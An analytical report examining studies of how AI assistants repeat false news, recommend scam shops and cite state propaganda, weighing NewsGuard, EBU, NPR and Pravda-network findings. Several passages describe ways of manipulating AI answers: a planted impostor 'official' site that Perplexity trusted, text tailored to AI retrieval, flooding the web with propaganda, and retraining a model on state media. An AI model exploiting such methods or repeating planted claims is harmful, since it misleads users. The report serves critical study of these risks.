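Netcraft contrasts its new result with its 2025 test, in which models from the GPT-4.1 family suggested 97 different domains for 50 brands. Of those domains, 33 (34%) did not belong to the brand, and most of the 33 were unregistered or inactive. Netcraft concluded that more than one user in three could be sent to the wrong site. But it counted each domain once, however often the models suggested it, so the share of answers with a wrong address could have been much lower.

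Netcraft argues that the danger has moved from invented addresses to live scam sites. This may be right, but a change in method could explain much of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results. The 2025 test used models that were not browsing the web, while the 2026 test used products that search. A model without search will tend to invent addresses, while one with search will tend to find real ones, including scam sites.

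### Promoted for AI, or found by ordinary search?

Netcraft presents the malicious links in its 2026 test as evidence that scammers are using generative engine optimization. The test doesn't establish that they are, because a fake shop can appear in an AI answer even if its owner never thought about AI.

Ordinary search also returns scam sites. Podqi's own press release describes fake storefronts reaching the front page of Google within days. *LOKI* (2025), a paper about finding search queries that return as many scam sites as possible, gives the example of a Bing query for which six of 20 results were scams. Given that aim, the rate is not typical, but it shows that an assistant could pick up scam sites simply by searching.

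In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, describes a shop whose promotion was clearly aimed at people. Squire saw an advertisement in a news app for a sweater from a supposedly retiring craftswoman, described the sweater to ChatGPT's new Shopping Research feature, which ran on a version of GPT-5, and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its offer of a 70% discount and its claim that only six sweaters were left. It also mentioned some bad reviews and recommended paying by credit card for protection. Because the question pointed towards the shop, ChatGPT failed more at recognizing a scam than at searching.

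A campaign against software developers that Netcraft described in 2025 gives better evidence of targeting. Scammers created a fake programming interface for the Solana cryptocurrency network and promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, under accounts with convincing histories. Netcraft believes they built these accounts for AI training systems to collect, and it found at least five developers who had copied the code into their own projects. The same material would have fooled a developer who found it through Google, so the intended audience is still partly a guess.

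An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows what targeting could achieve. They published a website about an invented species and, about three weeks later, a rival site posing as the official one. The rival had "(Official Website)" in its title and a statement that the original was untrustworthy. Perplexity, tested with eight models, accepted the impostor every time and warned users about the original. As with other planted claims about invented subjects, there was no independent page to check the sites against.

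Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study that compared manipulation techniques. It found that AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, but text tailored to AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Tailoring seems to help, though the doubled rate may still be low. The study doesn't show which techniques fake shops actually use.

Nobody appears to have checked how many of the scam shops that assistants recommend would also turn up in an ordinary search for the same question. Grossman and colleagues found that AI search draws less on popular websites, which might expose it to fake shops that Google ranks too low for most people to see. But an assistant can also leave out a scam site it has retrieved, as ChatGPT usually did in tests by Luo and colleagues, while users of ordinary search have to judge the sites themselves.

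## NewsGuard's audits of false news claims

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* is a recurring test of whether AI assistants repeat false claims in the news. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, started the tests in July 2024. Its best-known finding is that the repetition rate almost doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because NewsGuard tested different claims each time and the assistants had stopped refusing to answer by August 2025.

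### Ten claims and three ways of asking

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts choose ten claims from its database of false claims that are spreading online. The claims concern politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands. The analysts put each one to every assistant in three ways:

- **Innocent:** a neutral question about the claim.
- **Leading:** a question that assumes the claim is true and asks for more details.
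- **Malign:** a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the assistant's safeguards.

Each assistant gets 30 prompts, which makes 300 answers for ten assistants and 330 for eleven. An answer counts as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as a non-response if it neither refutes nor repeats it, and as misinformation if it repeats it, even with a warning to be cautious.

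NewsGuard publishes two rates that are easy to confuse. The repetition rate counts only responses that repeat misinformation, while the "fail rate" also includes non-responses, which are mostly described as refusals. VOA's *'Garbage in, garbage out'* gave 38.33% as the share of non-responses in September 2024, but that was the fail rate, and the share of non-responses was 20.33%.

Treating every non-response as a failure is rather harsh, because in the first hours of a war the most accurate answer may be that nobody has confirmed a report yet.

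Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a claim that spread online in June 2025, that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying into Iran during Iran's war with Israel. The tracking company and the airline both said that no such flight had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, the analysts asked 11 assistants about it, and six repeated it as fact. The British newspaper The Telegraph and a large Australian news site had reported the claim, so an assistant could have got it wrong by relying on established publishers. The audits therefore cover more than planted content, since a false claim can spread widely without anyone having written it for AI assistants.

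### Two years of results

The table shows the results of 11 monthly audits, rounded to whole percentages. The last column gives the share of answers, excluding non-responses, that repeated a false claim.

| Audit | Repeated | Non-response | Debunked | Repeated, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
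| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The 2024 figures come from NewsGuard's July through December editions. The 2025 figures come from its March, April and July editions, Talbot and Olson's June report, and NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

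NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. The 11 assistants it tested in January 2026 repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The public summary doesn't give the share of non-responses, so we can't calculate the rate among questions the assistants answered. That rate would be about 28% if they answered every question and about 31% if they didn't answer a tenth of them.

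NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) names the same 11 products but gives no public rate. Both 2026 audits used ChatGPT-5.2, which is older than OpenAI's current GPT-6 models. In a separate exercise in August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested assistants on foreign propaganda, as described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

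The scoring categories seem to have stayed the same across the audits, but the claims and the assistants changed. NewsGuard replaces the claims each time to test stories that are spreading at that moment. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 in the first audits and GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek was in the March 2025 audit but not the August one.

NewsGuard has also sometimes changed the kind of claim it tests. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) used only claims from a pro-Russian network of websites. The 24% published for that month is a fail rate, so it shouldn't be placed in a series with the 18% and 35%.

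### Why the rate rose in August 2025

Non-responses fell from 31% of answers in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard attributes the drop to web search. Assistants that once said their training data ended too early could now look up the story, but they might find the false version.

The 18% and 35% both count only repeated claims, but non-responses still affect them because they are part of the total. An assistant that refuses every question would have a repetition rate of zero. To see how often the assistants were wrong when they did answer, we can divide by the share of questions answered:

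August 2024: 0.18 / (1 − 0.31) = 0.26

August 2025: 0.35 / (1 − 0) = 0.35

By this measure, the rate rose by about a third instead of nearly doubling. Debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, so a user who asked one of these questions was more likely than a year earlier to get a correct answer, and also more likely to get a false one. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%.

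Which of these figures matters most depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. I would put more weight on false answers, because people may be less likely to look elsewhere after a confident falsehood than after a refusal.

Suppose that, apart from refusals, the assistants would have treated the August 2024 and August 2025 claims in the same way. Then, of the 31 percentage points of responses that had been refusals, 17 became answers that repeated false claims and 14 became debunks. That is an error rate of 55%, about twice the 26% for the questions the assistants were already answering. The higher rate would make sense if they had been refusing the hardest questions, though it is generous to assume that they would have treated both years' claims alike.

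Web search is a plausible cause, but the audits don't isolate its effect. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that AI companies had also updated their assistants to respond to more prompts. Separating the effects of the two changes would require testing the same model on the same claims with search on and off.

The July 2025 audit fits the explanation even less well. Non-responses were down to 5%, yet the assistants repeated false claims in only 20% of answers. If all of those non-responses had become false claims in August, the rate would have reached only 25%. The other ten points of August's rate must have come from something else, such as harder claims or changes to the assistants.

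Comparing the two Augusts also pairs one of the lowest months with one of the highest. From December 2024 to July 2025, the rate halved. The average repetition rate was 26% for the six 2024 audits in the table and 29% for the five from 2025. Among questions the assistants answered, the average fell from 34% to 31%. These averages don't suggest that assistants were becoming much worse at recognizing false news.

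### Thirty answers per assistant

NewsGuard first published scores for named assistants in September 2025, when it released its August results. The Decoder lists most of the scores. Inflection's Pi was worst, with false claims in 57% of its answers, followed by Perplexity at 47%, ChatGPT and Meta AI at 40%, and Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat at 37%. The rate was 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude.

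With 30 answers, a rate of 35% has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 30) = 0.17,

or 17 percentage points either way. Each answer moves an assistant's score by 3.3 points. Claude's lead over Gemini therefore comes down to two answers, and Gemini's apparent deterioration from 7% to 17% in a year is a change from two false answers to five. Some differences are too big to dismiss like this. Pi repeated false claims 17 times and Claude three times, on the same prompts. Perplexity went from none to 14 over the year, although on different claims.

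The 300 answers from all ten assistants cover only ten claims, so the margin of error for the combined rate is probably wider than the 5 points or so it would be if the answers were independent. Replacing one claim that every assistant debunks with one that every assistant repeats would raise the monthly rate by ten points.

The spread of the monthly rates gives a rough idea of the real uncertainty. If only chance varied from month to month and all answers were independent, the rates should have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, but across the 11 audits it is 7.0. Some of that variation may come from real changes in the assistants, but it is hard to believe that they got so much better in July 2025 and so much worse in August. A 17-point gap is unusual in this series, but five of the 55 pairs of months differ by at least that much.

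A larger sample of claims would reduce random error, but the rate would still apply only to false stories spreading at the time of the audit, not to news questions in general.

### Objections and NewsGuard's replies

Some critics object to the malign prompts because a person who asks for a fake news script already knows that the story is false. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug" and argues that propagandists use assistants this way. That justifies testing malign prompts, but not averaging their results with the others. Writing propaganda on request and misinforming a curious reader are different faults, and a single rate doesn't show how common each one is.

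Malign prompts can lead assistants to repeat false claims much more often than other prompts do. VOA reported that about 70% of the repeated claims in September 2024 came from malign prompts. The assistants repeated a claim in 54 of 300 answers that month, so about 38 of those answers came from the 100 malign prompts and 16 from the 200 innocent and leading ones, which gives repetition rates of about 38% and 8%. The 8% is much closer to what an ordinary user would have experienced, though it still includes leading questions. The split may have been different by August 2025, when the assistants no longer refused anything.

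Another objection is that few people ask about these claims. NewsGuard replies that users are most likely to turn to AI for breaking news, elections and wars, but it offers no usage data to support this. The stronger defense is that a false claim about a war can do harm even if only a small fraction of users ask about it, and the audit doesn't need to represent everyday questions to test for that risk.

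NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises custom testing for AI companies and licenses to its database of false claims. NewsGuard says its testing has reduced failures by two-thirds or more. High failure rates help sell these services, just as Podqi's figures on fake shops help sell its own. NewsGuard's methodology page doesn't address this criticism. Licensing could also inflate scores, because a company that licensed the database might do well on claims taken from it without getting better at recognizing other false claims.

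Independent replication would settle some of these doubts, but it is difficult. NewsGuard says, correctly, that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, because the companies update their models and new fact-checks appear online. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell a mistaken audit from one that was right at the time. NewsGuard says it has given researchers fresh claims and prompts on request. Publishing every prompt and answer would at least let outsiders check the scoring.

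New fact-checks may help less than expected. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims in August. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles correcting it.

### Voice assistants and other languages

NewsGuard has used the same three kinds of prompt on voice assistants. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, with 60 prompts per assistant. Gemini repeated a false claim in 14 answers (23%), ChatGPT in 13 (22%) and Alexa+ in none.

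The malign prompts asked for a script that narrated the claim as if it were true. The article gives failure rates of 45% and 50% for these prompts but is inconsistent about which rate is ChatGPT's and which is Gemini's. Either way, the two assistants together complied with 19 of 40 malign prompts (48%), which leaves eight false answers to the 80 innocent and leading prompts (10%). These rates are close to those for text assistants in September 2024, so the overall figure of 22% or 23% again depends mostly on malign prompts.

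How often the chatbots repeated false claims also depended on the subject. Gemini repeated pro-Kremlin claims in six of 15 answers and ChatGPT in five of 15, but together they repeated a health claim only once. NewsGuard could therefore have found a noticeably lower rate by testing more health claims and fewer pro-Kremlin ones.

Blachez and colleagues suggest that Alexa+ did well because it has access to accurate news sources, and Amazon told them about its partnerships with news agencies and more than 200 local newspapers. Good sources could help an assistant answer innocent questions, but it doesn't need them to refuse to write a fake radio report. Stricter rules about what Alexa+ will produce are therefore at least as likely an explanation. Its result of zero out of 60 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

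In 2025, NewsGuard compared ten assistants in seven languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, give these failure rates:

| Language | False claims and non-responses combined |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that the assistants generate more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. The failure rates can't establish this because they combine false claims with refusals, so an assistant that refused more often in Russian would also have a higher failure rate there. Testing the conclusion would require separate rates for each. They also write that users in other languages are at least as vulnerable as English speakers, but the failure rates for Italian and French are lower than for English.

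The English figure of 43% includes non-responses, so it is comparable to the fail rates in the monthly series, which were 49% in August 2024 and 40% in June 2025, and not to the 35% of August 2025.

### Ordinary news questions

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used questions that people had actually asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 such questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions included why the US had bombed Yemen and how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

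Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinions ("editorialization") and context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

An answer could be correct in every detail and still count among the 45% with a significant issue because it gave no source or its link didn't support what it said. The 20% with accuracy problems is the closest equivalent to NewsGuard's rate, but it also covers outdated figures and altered quotations, which don't necessarily come from a false story in circulation.

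In one of the worst answers, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute and quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were serious reporting. It linked the quotation to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information. Nobody had planted the segment, but as with the hot-dog article, the assistant treated a joke as evidence.

The 45% figure depends heavily on the questions, even though they came from the public. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% for the World Cup question. Fast-changing stories were among the hardest, which fits NewsGuard's experience with breaking news.

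The broadcasters also added a request to use their own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster DW. Few ordinary users would write this, and it gave the assistants another way to make sourcing errors. The graders also had a stake in the results, because their employers worry about losing audiences to AI assistants, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work.

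### Why the rates don't share a scale

The assistants rank differently in the two studies. Gemini had the second-lowest rate of the ten assistants in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, but the broadcasters found significant issues in 76% of its answers, by far the highest rate among the four assistants they tested. Perplexity had the second-highest rate in NewsGuard's audit and the lowest in the broadcasters' study, at 30%.

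Sourcing explains much of the difference. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and 15% of Perplexity's, but NewsGuard doesn't score sourcing. An assistant can reject a false story without linking to good evidence, or accurately cite a page that is wrong. The tests were also two or three months apart, so the products may have changed.

| Study | Questions | What counts as a failure | Treatment of refusals | Result |
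|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, asked three ways | Repeating the claim | Kept in the total | 35% |
| NewsGuard, voice assistants | 20 false claims, asked three ways | Repeating the claim | Kept in the total | 0% to 23% |
| NewsGuard, seven languages | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim or not answering | Counted as failures | 34% to 55% |
| BBC and EBU | 30 questions from audiences | Any significant issue | Left out | 45% |

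No simple conversion would make these figures comparable. We could include or exclude refusals consistently if every study published them, but we can't work out from the broadcasters' data how the assistants would have answered a malign prompt about a Chinese cargo plane. A direct comparison would require the same assistants to answer both sets of questions in the same week, with one group of graders applying both scoring systems.

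Comparisons within one study are safer. The BBC published a smaller study of its own in February 2025, and the share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. Refusals fell from 3% in the first round to 0.5% across the whole international study, so on these questions the assistants improved while refusing less. Better models may not be the only reason, since EBU notes that "this time" the broadcasters used the free versions, which suggests that the first round used others.

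EBU (2025) said it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the previous year's figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and it does not appear to have published a second international round.

The closest thing to a newer version of NewsGuard's audits is a British benchmark from autumn 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Fact-checkers asked several leading assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the assistants repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Their more typical mistakes were giving outdated figures as current and presenting a rule from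 one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

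## State propaganda and partisan websites in chatbot answers

In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to test whether people who ask a chatbot about such stories are worse off than those who use an ordinary search engine. NewsGuard's regular audits don't make this comparison.

### Fifteen false stories

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that the three governments or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check for each. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

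NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR doesn't give the model versions. NPR journalists ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. They also examined the AI summaries on the first three search engines (Yandex rarely produced one).

NPR then asked three things about each AI answer:

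- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyze the claim or its sources at any point?
- Did it reach the correct conclusion?

Three yeses made the answer a debunk and three noes a complete fail. Any mixture was "muddled".

One answer from Meta AI shows why the middle category is useful. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunks, which seems right, because many readers would have stopped before that point.

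On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. If the 180 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But there were 12 answers for each narrative, and if those were moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3), the margin would be about 13 points.

The AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but a smaller share than the chatbots did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries mostly failed to debunk them, but appeared for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions. DuckDuckGo's summaries were in between.

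### Chatbots against a page of links

Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while AI summaries failed more often. This comparison is the best feature of the design because ordinary search provides a baseline for the same questions. A debunking rate of 75% is hard to judge on its own without knowing how difficult the questions were.

The companies mainly objected to the choice of queries. Google said that they were "rare" and didn't represent normal use, and DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. This is a fair objection to treating the three-quarters as a rate for everyday questions. But the chatbots and search engines got the same queries, so rarity can't easily explain why one group did better than the other.

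Scoring a page of links is different from scoring an answer, however. NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link on it uncritically repeated the false story. A link could count as relevant if it gave broader context without addressing the claim. If nine links blamed Ukraine for shelling the monastery and the tenth led to a reliable article about the war's damage to historic buildings, the page would pass, even though a user might click only on the first link. A chatbot that read all ten pages and repeated the majority view would fail.

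This generous rule makes the chatbots' advantage over search more convincing, because it was easy for a results page to pass. It also makes the finding that AI summaries did worse than links less certain, because some of the pages that passed may have left users no better informed than a bad summary would.

Google also objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. That could be true of muddled answers, but NPR's comparison with search counted only answers that did not challenge the false narrative at all. Microsoft said its AI answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Microsoft no longer produces a summary for the queries it failed in NPR's test, and Google has updated some of its responses, so repeating the same questions now would make both companies look better than they did in July.

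AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates as search results linked to them, so avoiding propaganda sites doesn't seem to explain why the chatbots did better. Unlike a list of links, though, a chatbot can comment on its sources. When the researchers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Such sources may still do harm, because they appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded.

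### The dispute over the Pravda network

Much of the concern about propaganda in AI answers focuses on the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that copy and translate material from pro-Kremlin sources. The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers think the sites are really meant for AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of flooding the web with propaganda so that large language models absorb it.

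The articles may be reaching training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found the network's content in Common Crawl, which many developers use for training, and signs that models had absorbed some of it. DFRLab's earlier investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found that Wikipedia pages, user-written notes on X and chatbot answers all cited the network. The articles are therefore in places where AI developers might collect them, but developers filter their data, so these findings don't establish how much the articles change a trained model's answers.

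The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025), which tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. When it published the audit, NewsGuard also launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations.

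Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different conclusion. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 through the public websites. They used four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern:

13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 sessions = 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

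Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about well-known claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The last five closely matched details in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots cited Pravda in 34 of 320 answers (11%) to the NewsGuard and Pravda-specific questions, and in none of the 96 answers to the questions about well-known claims.

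Alyukov and colleagues therefore argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, such as the lack of reliable reporting on an alleged laboratory in Armenia. They say that if grooming had worked, Pravda should also have appeared in answers to general questions.

The average combines chatbots with very different rates. Nearly all of the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which gave only 80 answers to the ten narrower questions about obscure claims, so it must have cited the network in roughly a third of those answers or more.

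Most of these answers did not endorse the claim, but four used a Pravda link to support it. Of the other 30, about two-thirds cautioned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, while the rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one warned that the website itself was a source of disinformation.

The study also found that 17 of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link to support the false claim. Those chatbots may have relied on other websites that carried the same story, on pages they read but did not cite, or on their training data. They may also have made a mistake of their own, which Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

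### Can both explanations be right?

Expecting Pravda articles to appear in answers to every kind of question is a demanding test of grooming. The commercial experiments with invented products showed that a planted page has the best chance where it has the least competition, so propaganda that floods the web should appear first in data voids, where there are few reliable pages. The lack of reliable pages explains why an assistant uses a bad source, but the volume of propaganda may explain why that source belongs to the Pravda network.

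Alyukov and colleagues think the network is unlikely to be targeting data voids on purpose, because a targeted campaign would concentrate on obscure subjects, while this network translates pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. Their argument about intent is reasonable, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them.

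Riddle, a publication about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, and Lawfare also describes propaganda as exploiting data voids. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found some support for this combined view. According to NPR, Wack's working paper shows that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are both many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

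The two explanations suggest different remedies. If scarcity is the main problem, more reporting on neglected subjects should help. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once the fact-checks are in its training data, which could take months. If the network's volume is the main problem, AI companies could block its websites, but this wouldn't block copies of its stories on other sites.

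Overstating the threat can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets, so a headline saying that Russia has infected Western AI could help the people who run the network.

### Why the rates range from 5% to 57%

The three general questions explain little of the gap between NewsGuard's 33.5% and the 5% found by Alyukov's team. They made up less than a quarter of the answers, and even if all 21 false answers came from the ten narrower questions, the rate for those would be only 21 ÷ 320, or 6.6%.

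The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots whether a claim was true and requested a yes or no, which invites a chatbot to check the claim. They say NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters. Malign prompts also produced most of the repeated claims in at least one of NewsGuard's regular audits. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots, and NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from each difference.

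The critics also accuse NewsGuard of confusing claims that a chatbot repeated with those it flagged as disinformation. Such confusion doesn't seem to explain the 33.5% figure, since NewsGuard separately reported responses that debunked the claims.

A third study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), directly measured the effect of a question's wording. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 about five subjects related to the war in Ukraine. For each subject, ISD asked a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. On military recruitment, for example, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, while the malicious one asked for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street".

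ISD asked each question in five languages and collected 300 answers, 18% of which cited Russian state media or other sources linked to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five questions of each type, but we would expect them to rise in this order, since an assistant asked for evidence of Ukrainian war crimes will look for pages that allege them.

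Only two of the links in the ISD study led to the Pravda network. This fits the data-void explanation, because the questions were about widely covered subjects. It also shows that links to the Pravda network are a poor measure of Russian influence in general, since the chatbots cited the state broadcaster RT and similar outlets more often, sometimes through other websites. For example, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website when it answered the same question in Italian, Spanish and German.

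The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned fake human rights group that the founder of Russia's Wagner mercenary force set up. The claims were bizarre, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52%. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

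The models tested included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Small 3.2. OpenAI objected that its model had been retired and was never the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral said its ready-made assistant has safeguards that the raw model lacks. Both objections limit how far the results apply to ordinary users, though businesses build products on such models.

The highest rate comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, it asked ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses. But FDD's list of propaganda outlets includes Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded news network, which alone came up 52% of the time. The rate would be much lower if Al Jazeera were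 classified as a legitimate news source with a government owner.

| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | Repeating the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, ten of them narrow | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| The same answers | The same questions | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
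| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five subjects, asked three ways | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| FDD, October to November 2025 | Three international conflicts | Citing any "state-aligned" outlet | 57% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |

FDD also compared some answers with ordinary search. When it asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in Google's first 100 results. The researchers seem to have picked these examples because an assistant had cited a striking source, and they didn't look for cases where only Google returned propaganda. NPR's comparison is better evidence because it covered all of its questions, and it found largely similar rates for assistants and search.

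None of these studies began with a representative sample of what people ask. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, came closer by sampling documented propaganda and news items and generating questions automatically. Across five models, they found substantially less propaganda than the earlier small tests had suggested, and it was particularly rare in answers to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. The Russia-Ukraine war still seems riskier than most subjects. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) compared the sources that chat assistants used for five topics, and found that the assistants used the most disinformation sites when answering about the war.

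### State media and the language of the question

A government that controls its country's newspapers can influence AI answers without planting anything for AI to find. Much of the text in the country's language will be favorable to the government, and developers will train their models on that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this through six connected studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026).

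In CulturaX, an open collection of training text, about 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64%) contained passages that matched state-coordinated news, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests they had trained on similar text.

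Next, the researchers gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, additional training on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, gives an example. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained model said no and described China as a democracy.

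This is the strongest evidence that the text itself can cause the change, because the researchers controlled the model's training text. But the last material used in training has extra influence on a model, so the same articles would probably have less effect when mixed into a full training set.

The researchers then tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who did not know which answer came from which language, found the Chinese version more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Similarly, in other countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favorable to those in power than answers in English.

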